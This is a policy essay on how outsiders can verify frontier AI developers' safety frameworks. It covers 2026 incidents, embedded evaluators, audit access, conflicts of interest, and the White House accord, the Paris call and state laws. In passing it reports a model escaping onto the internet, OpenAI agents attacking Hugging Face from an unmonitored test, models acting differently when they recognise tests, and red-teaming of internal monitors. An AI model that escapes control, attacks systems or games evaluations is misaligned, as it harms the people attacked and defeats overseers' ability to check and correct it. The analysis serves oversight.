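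### OpenAI's preparedness team and its new rules

Alarming reports about AI companies are sometimes wrong. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and Engadget corrected its own story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). OpenAI said the team's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The only change Engadget could identify was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

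The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had also left recently. Changes like these could weaken a company's judgement at a bad time, but they do not show that it broke a promise. OpenAI's framework makes the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders responsible for oversight, so OpenAI might still have complied with it even if the original report had been true.

OpenAI's revision of the framework could matter more. Constantin reported that most of the document dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI now finds it inadequate for the models it is building. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. It had also extended monitoring to all internal use of its frontier models with tools, and decided to train those models without live internet access.

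All of these changes make the rules stricter, which counts against the suspicion that OpenAI is rewriting its framework to escape it. But OpenAI's wording about internal review has become looser. In April 2025, it wrote that the Safety Advisory Group reviews its reports on capabilities and safeguards. In November 2026, it wrote that the group "may" review its determinations. The later statement is from a blog post, not a policy, and the change may mean nothing. Still, SaferAI marks down this kind of wording, and a company can satisfy it without holding any reviews.

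### Frameworks, incidents and the decisions that followed

| Decision in 2026 | What the company gave up | What prompted it | Role of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts Astra | Time, and wider access to its cyber functions | Its own tests, soon after a breach | Set the threshold and required safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses training in summer | Two weeks of some training, longer for its largest run | The breach, then also the evidence about Astra | Small at first, larger after 7 August |
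| OpenAI stops training in September | 11 days of work on its most capable models | A model's escape onto the internet | No clear role |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Its own tests, under standards it had tightened after the breach | Partial |
| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | Its leaders' wish for a higher standard | Probably none |

Only the restrictions on Astra fit the pattern in the fourth premise, in which a model crosses a named threshold and the company gives something up as a result. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.5 as High in April, before the breach, but still made the model available. In the other cases, companies were willing to stop, which is good news, but mostly for reasons outside their frameworks.

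Like OpenAI's spending on monitoring, a pause after a public breach is weak evidence that a company is careful. Suppose a careful company would pause 90% of the time after such a breach, and a company that cares only about its image would pause 75% of the time. Seeing the pause multiplies the odds that the company is careful by 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2. If instead only the company knew about the danger, and the careful one would pause 60% of the time and the other 15%, the same pause would multiply the odds by four. Outsiders rarely hear about the decisions companies make in private, though they would learn the most from them.

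Companies choose which safety decisions to publicize. A company has much more reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety than to announce that it found a worrying result, decided it was ambiguous and carried on. The public record therefore probably contains a larger share of kept promises than the companies' internal records do.

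## What outside verification can and cannot establish

Companies choose which safety decisions to publicise, so outsiders need another way to find out whether a company acted on its triggers. The argument's fifth premise is that they have one. People use the word "audit" for everything from reading a company's reports to spending months in its offices, and these checks can establish very different things.

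### Four kinds of check

| Kind of check | What the outsider sees | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Documents the company publishes | What the company claims, and whether its documents agree with each other | Whether the claims are true |
| Third-party evaluation | The model, often only through the interface that customers use | That the model can do at least what it did in the tests | What it could do with more effort, and whether the company followed its policy |
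| Review of a risk report | The company's argument, sometimes with confidential evidence | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the company left evidence out |
| Compliance audit | Decision records, test logs, staff and the model | Whether the company did what its framework requires | Whether the framework requires enough |

Disclosure can expose some failures. For example, anyone could see that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. But the system cards that companies publish with new models can include little about how testers reached their results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

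In a third-party evaluation, an outsider tests the model directly. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over 10 business days to learn whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. One task was a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the test is not evidence that Anthropic followed its framework.

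Compliance audits need much more access. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards for them, and its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system through an API (the interface that other software uses to reach a model), with limited non-public information. A more extensive audit lasts months. Auditors get deeper access to the system, read unredacted safety cases, interview staff in several departments and monitor some things continuously. At the highest level, they verify continuously, with a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance, and look for deliberate deception.

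METR tested Opus 5.5 with roughly the lowest level of access. Verifying premise five requires more access, because a model's answers cannot show who read the test results or what they decided.

### Checking one claim from start to finish

Suppose the developer of Heron announces: "This model is below the biological threshold." A verifier would have to check six things.

| What to check | Question | Does the verifier need confidential access? |
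|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Did the company consider the attackers and weapons that matter most? | Partly: the framework gives an outline, but the details could help an attacker |
| Tests | Do they cover the hardest steps, and did the company report every result? | Yes |
| Elicitation | Did the testers bring out Heron's full ability? | Yes |
| Safeguards | Did refusals hide Heron's ability, and would they stop an attacker? | Partly: anyone can attack the public product, but only the company has the logs |
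| Model version | Did the company test the same model that it sells or uses? | Yes |
| Decision | Who judged the results, what did they see, and did they follow the framework? | Yes |

If the company's threat model covered only novices who want to make a known pathogen, Heron could fall below the threshold and still greatly help an expert design a new one. A verifier who accepted that threat model could confirm all the later steps without noticing this.

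A company might run ten tests and publish only the six with reassuring results. Each published figure would be accurate, so the verifier has to see the unpublished results too to detect the omission.

To elicit Heron's dangerous capabilities, a verifier needs a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and enough time to work with it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

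Suppose there is an even chance that Heron is above the threshold. If it is, a team with 20 days would discover this 80% of the time and a team with four days 40% of the time, and neither team ever raises a false alarm. If the team finds nothing, the chance that Heron really is below the threshold is

- after 20 days: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%
- after four days: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 63%

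These probabilities are invented, but a short test that finds nothing will always be weaker evidence than a long one with the same methods.

Strictly speaking, safeguards cannot put a model below a capability threshold. They matter here because a refusal can look like inability, and because the public depends on them if the company is wrong about the threshold. They can also fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that the company had missed. Anthropic raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result, though to no higher than "low". During those months, a reviewer who relied on Anthropic's own description of its safeguards would have missed the gap too.

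Companies keep training models after testing them, and use some internally for months before release. Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July. METR published its review of the section on automated R&D on 5 November, 113 days after that cutoff. By then, Anthropic had completed at least two more unreleased models, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. A claim about "this model" therefore needs a precise identifier and a date.

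The verifier also needs the records of the decision. If the company's experts thought Heron had crossed the threshold and an executive overruled them, the published conclusion would look the same as if everyone had agreed.

Even a careful verifier will have some doubt about each step. With 90% confidence in each of the six, and if the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are sound is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

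If one step was faulty, the verifier could no longer say that the company's evidence had established that Heron was below the threshold. Heron might still be below it, since a bad test can give the right answer by luck.

### Testing by governments

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each described some of this work in September 2025. OpenAI gave the British institute versions of its models without the usual refusals so that testers could examine its safeguards against biological misuse more thoroughly. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business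 day.

Taxpayers fund both bodies, so neither depends on the companies for income. Government testers can also hold security clearances, which would help with the nuclear questions that OpenAI says it cannot fully study outside a classified setting. Their results can be useful even when a company's framework does not cover what they tested. For example, the British institute's published results on the simulated network allowed outsiders to judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High.

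But companies gave access voluntarily on both sides of the Atlantic, and neither body could stop a release. A company that disliked its results could have a different evaluator test its next model, or skip outside testing.

Most outside evaluators have less access than this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe how limited model access, information and time can make an evaluation less rigorous. They propose a common way to describe evaluators' access, because the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

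### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports arguing that its models' risks are low. For a pilot in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, a draft review by its internal stress-testing team, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees.

The most useful of these reviews for outsiders may be the one METR (2026) published in May. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, which METR thought showed little about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small and the questions were not detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

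METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Someone who read only the report would have reached a correct belief for poor reasons and had no reason to notice. The review also shows that METR will criticise a company it depends on for access, and that Anthropic will allow it to.

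The reviews differ in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion.

A company's power to veto reviews can affect how much readers learn from the ones it allows. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, three of them critical, and the company blocks two of those three. The public sees eight reviews, of which one, or 12.5%, is critical, when the true share is 30%. Each favourable review would be as honest as before, but the lack of critical ones would be much weaker evidence in the company's favour. It therefore helps if evaluators announce a review before they know its result, so that readers can tell if it is never published.

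### An assessment with much deeper access

In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This is the closest an outsider has come to checking premise five at a frontier developer, because Anthropic's framework has a threshold for that speedup. Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers.

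In this investigation, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's threshold were simply twice the earlier rate, it would be unclear from this estimate whether Anthropic had crossed it, because the interval includes values on both sides. Anthropic's actual wording is more complicated and leaves more room for judgement.

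METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing its official finding. Based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed.

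Outsiders with exceptional access could say that the threshold had plausibly been crossed, but they could not tell whether it actually had been, because its wording was unclear and the measurements were noisy. More access would not have settled the question without a clearer threshold, like the common floors that Anterola and colleagues propose.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but not whether the missing evidence would lead another expert to the same conclusion.

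Anthropic's policy gives outside review a formal role, but someone has to request it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. Anthropic arranged the METR reviews itself.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded" evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and ask staff to explain their decisions, whereas a pre-release tester sees only a nearly finished model.

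Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described three tiers:

1. Evaluators with a narrow task need Anthropic's approval to publish.
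2. Evaluators with more information can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
3. METR has employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

OpenAI named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

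The table gives the terms for four of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
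| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing about internal-only models may appear |

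None of these terms gives an evaluator the power to delay a release. Transluce comes closest to having leverage. It will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them even if they are not made public. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the assessors' staff and chooses which employees they may speak to. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI screen people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but the company being assessed decides how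 to apply them.

Conversations with employees are the most contested part of outside verification. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

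Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model. If no document records the warning, OpenAI can keep the story out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then reveal that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. This offers some protection, but readers would not learn what the engineer said.

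OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. A six-week pilot is also a sensible way to learn which rules work before staff hand over their most sensitive data.

But interviews are useful only if employees feel free to speak. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator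 cannot tell whether an employee who reports no concerns has none or is afraid to raise them.

The OpenAI pilots also address a different subject from premise five. They concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which may well be where the greatest dangers lie, but as described, none of them is an audit of whether OpenAI applied the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework.

### The state of evaluation science

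An evaluator with complete access would still have imperfect tests. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Evaluations are less accurate for many agents working together than for a single model, because there are more sources of variation. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

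Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that test results apply outside the specific settings of a test, but he thought evaluators now had fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce called evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety. These views are compatible, because tests can find particular faults reliably and still be a poor basis for declaring a model safe. A company that says its model is below a threshold needs tests that can support a declaration of safety.

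Standards for outside verification are also at an early stage. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists a technical report on third-party assessments from August 2025, but more than a year later OpenAI could still reasonably say that embedded evaluation had no agreed rules.

### Who does the checking, and who pays

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, gave NPR an estimate of only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Even a strong team cannot read everything. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

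In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, made a similar objection to Anthropic's arrangement. Large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while METR has six people at Anthropic. Krell expected those six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He still thought the arrangement was better than none, and suggested judging Anthropic by whether the number of evaluators grows as its models become more capable.

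Payment creates a conflict of interest, as it did for the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose other business if it wrote a damaging report. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

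Non-profits avoid part of this problem. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. METR takes no payment for its assessments either, and its *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR receives free access and computing from AI companies, and it has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

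These ties are hard to remove because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked with people who build them. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems, made this point to NPR. Disclosure, rotation and limits on personal conflicts would help. Each company currently chooses its own evaluators. Assigning them at random, which was part of the successful package in Gujarat, would require many more evaluators and a body that could make companies accept them.

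### Trade secrets and security

The companies have serious reasons to limit what evaluators can see and publish. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, defended the heavy redactions in METR's November report on both grounds. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that explaining exactly what had accelerated Anthropic's research could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

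Evaluators can also leak developers' secrets. METR has reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that holds secrets from several competing developers would be an attractive target, and a careless employee could pass a method from one developer to another.

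Evaluators can partly answer this concern by adopting the same precautions as the companies. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and withholds information at the strictest level from most of its own staff. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), METR has separated the team at Anthropic from other colleagues, and Anthropic withholds its model architecture because the evaluators may also work for rivals.

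The case for secrecy also depends on the type of evidence. It is strong for methods that speed up AI research and for biological tests whose details an attacker could use. It is much weaker for the date of a safety decision, the name of the person who approved it, or whether a required test took place. Those facts would rarely help a competitor or a terrorist, and they are most of what an outsider needs to judge whether a company followed its framework.

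Where the evidence must stay secret, a second evaluator could examine the unredacted material and report whether it agrees with the first. This would cost more and expose the secrets to more people, but the public would no longer have to depend on one organisation's reading of the evidence.

### What a shared list adds to verification

When companies name the same risks, evaluators can specialise. SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra and is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It can bring the same expertise to both companies, and could run the same tests if both agreed.

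An evaluator can also choose one risk to assess across companies without waiting for them to agree on it. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm within those companies. The companies decided which non-public evidence could appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but they had no editorial control. Neither Meta nor OpenAI had a capability threshold for loss of control in its own framework, so an auditor who checked only the risks listed in those frameworks would not have assessed this one as a category.

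An auditor could have confirmed, without considering cyberattacks, that Anthropic followed every line of its voluntary policy when it released Claude Mythos Preview. An audit of any of the twelve companies against its own framework would also leave out concentration of power.

To find an unlisted danger, an evaluator needs freedom to explore. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. In October, METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered vulnerabilities that were new to the evaluators. But nobody can specify in advance what access an evaluator will need to explore. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets its staff request more access when they find something unexpected, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

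## Joint standards bodies, accords and laws

Evaluators who work inside an AI company depend on it for access and often have to measure it against thresholds it wrote. An arrangement that covers many developers could set a common threshold, appoint checkers the developers do not control, and penalize developers that fall short. No arrangement that companies or governments had announced by early December 2026 does all three.

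Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body. Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September, and a partly different group signed a declaration in Paris in November. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws, and Australia has announced one.

| Arrangement | Risks named | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | Who pays the checker | Penalty | Who is outside |
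|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | None announced | The authority would set testing standards | Outside auditors that it certifies | Not settled, probably industry | Not settled | Companies that do not join |
| White House accord | Cyber, biological, chemical, models hacking systems unprompted | Each company | An internal team and an outside auditor | The company | None | Every developer except six American companies |
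| Paris call | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control | National authorities, once they set or recognise standards | Independent evaluators, "as appropriate" | Not specified | None | The US and China; Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | Each company, subject to the Commission's review | The Commission, and usually independent evaluators | The EU for its own staff, the company for evaluators | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Meta is outside the Code but not the Act |
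| California SB 53 | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, models evading control | Each company | The state attorney general | No auditor required | Up to $1 million per violation | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less, for most duties |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Close to California's | Each company | A state office and the attorney general | No auditor required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Smaller developers, for most duties |
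| Australia's proposal | "Serious risks", not yet defined | National AI standards | A new regulator and independent evaluators | Not settled | "Significant", amount not settled | Not settled |

### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the strongest models before companies release them. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the work would require first-rate engineers and a great deal of computing. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

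The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had already launched, but this is unconfirmed. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors.

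A common test would let outsiders compare models, and the risk of losing certification would give auditors a reason to work honestly. But auditors would still have a reason to please developers if each developer chose and paid its own. The authority could remove much of that conflict by assigning and paying the auditors itself, as in the Gujarat experiment, but the reported plan includes only certification.

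FINRA is a private, member-funded body, but it has powers that the AI companies cannot create by agreement. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

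FINRA's predecessor shows why that supervision matters. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as $20⅛. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. On 1,000 shares, the difference was worth $125 to the dealers.

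The National Association of Securities Dealers was supposed to police these firms but had failed to, and the firms had great influence over it. In 1996 the SEC censured the association, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. Researchers could detect the problem because the prices were public, and the SEC had the authority over the association to correct it. AI developers publish nothing as revealing as those prices, and no agency would have such authority over the planned body.

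Stan reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, and that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. A private body could still have some force without federal oversight. Members could sign contracts that let the body fine them, and insurers or large customers could refuse to deal with a company it expelled. Unless the companies agree to something like this, a developer that dislikes a ruling can simply leave.

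### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
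2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

This design suits failures in which a company does not know what its systems are doing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test that OpenAI was not monitoring. An internal team that had to list every unmonitored test might have found this one before the attack.

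The accord is much less useful for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, because it contains no thresholds. The National Law Review notes that it also sets no auditor qualifications, independence rules or testing methods, and does not require findings to be published. No agency supervises compliance, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it. If an auditor found serious problems, the board committee would have to ensure that the company fixed them, but the public might never learn about them.

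CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced dates for some of these steps on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

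The dates make some promises easier to check but leave very little time for the checking. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December leaves about 19 working days, excluding public holidays, before the end of January. According to the AEF-1 standard, a single independent evaluation often needs longer than that. The first board reviews will therefore probably focus more on whether the controls exist than on whether they work. The announcement also does not make clear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own.

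Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells assurance services and could gain from stricter accreditation, but the same question arose in accountancy. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies and to punish bad audits. AI has no equivalent, though California's Assembly Bill 1405 proposes a modest start, in which AI auditors would enrol with the state and people could report their misconduct to it.

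### The Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the talks that led to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers also promise to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

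Unlike the accord, the call gives public authorities a role in setting the rules. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance", overseen by national authorities, with safety standards that those authorities have set or recognised. In a country without such standards, this promise requires nothing yet. The promise on outside testing is also weak, because developers need only support it "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now admits evaluators on its own terms could honour the call without changing those terms.

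*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. It also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks enforcement power. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit likewise found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

Published versions of the Paris call differ in their signatories and wording, so an auditor would first have to establish who had promised what. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, and says that others may still join. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate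 results, but the Canadian text does not.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris call. Of the twelve developers with published frameworks, six signed in Washington and four in Paris (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI), so the number that signed at least one is

6 + 4 − 2 = 8

Amazon, G42, Magic and Naver did not sign either document, and neither did any Chinese developer. The United States and China did not sign the Paris call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

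### Breaking one's own rules and missing a common floor

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they write and publish. The state's definition of catastrophic risk determines which harms the frameworks must address, but each company decides how capable a model must be before stronger protections apply.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, test equally capable models on a simulated corporate network. Alder's framework requires stronger safeguards if a model takes over the network at least once in ten runs, while Birch's requires them only if it does so at least five times. Both models succeed three times, and both companies release them without adding safeguards. California could fine Alder for breaking its framework. Birch's model is just as dangerous, but California could not fine Birch on the same grounds because it followed its own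 framework.

A common floor would treat them alike. If the law required stronger safeguards after two successes in ten, both companies would have broken it.

A law that enforces only a company's own promises can therefore discourage companies from making careful promises. Alder's lawyers might advise it to raise its trigger to five successes, or to replace the number with a phrase such as "substantial capability". A maximum fine of $1 million is probably too small to have much of this effect, but a fine large enough to deter violations would also make companies promise less. California also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

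Common floors also have faults. A regulator has to choose the test and the number, the test may become too easy for new models within months, and companies may do no more than the floor requires. For cyberattacks, these faults seem less serious than the unfairness between Alder and Birch, but for biological weapons nobody yet has the estimates needed to defend a number. A law could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum and holding companies to any stricter promise until they give notice of a change.

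The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to setting a floor, because it barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that standard to Birch without the state setting a number in advance, but Birch would have had less warning of what the law required. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

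Neither state requires an outside audit. Illinois Senate Bill 315 provides for audits from 2028, which should make violations easier to detect. But auditors who compared each company only with its own framework would find a violation at Alder but not at Birch.

California's Senate Bill 813 offered a reward in place of a penalty. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Companies might accept demanding standards in return for that protection. They might also look for the least demanding certifier. If five certifiers each had an independent 20% chance of passing an unsafe model, a developer free to try all of them would find at least one willing to pass it with probability

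1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The state could reduce this problem by requiring developers to disclose every rejection.

### The European Commission's powers

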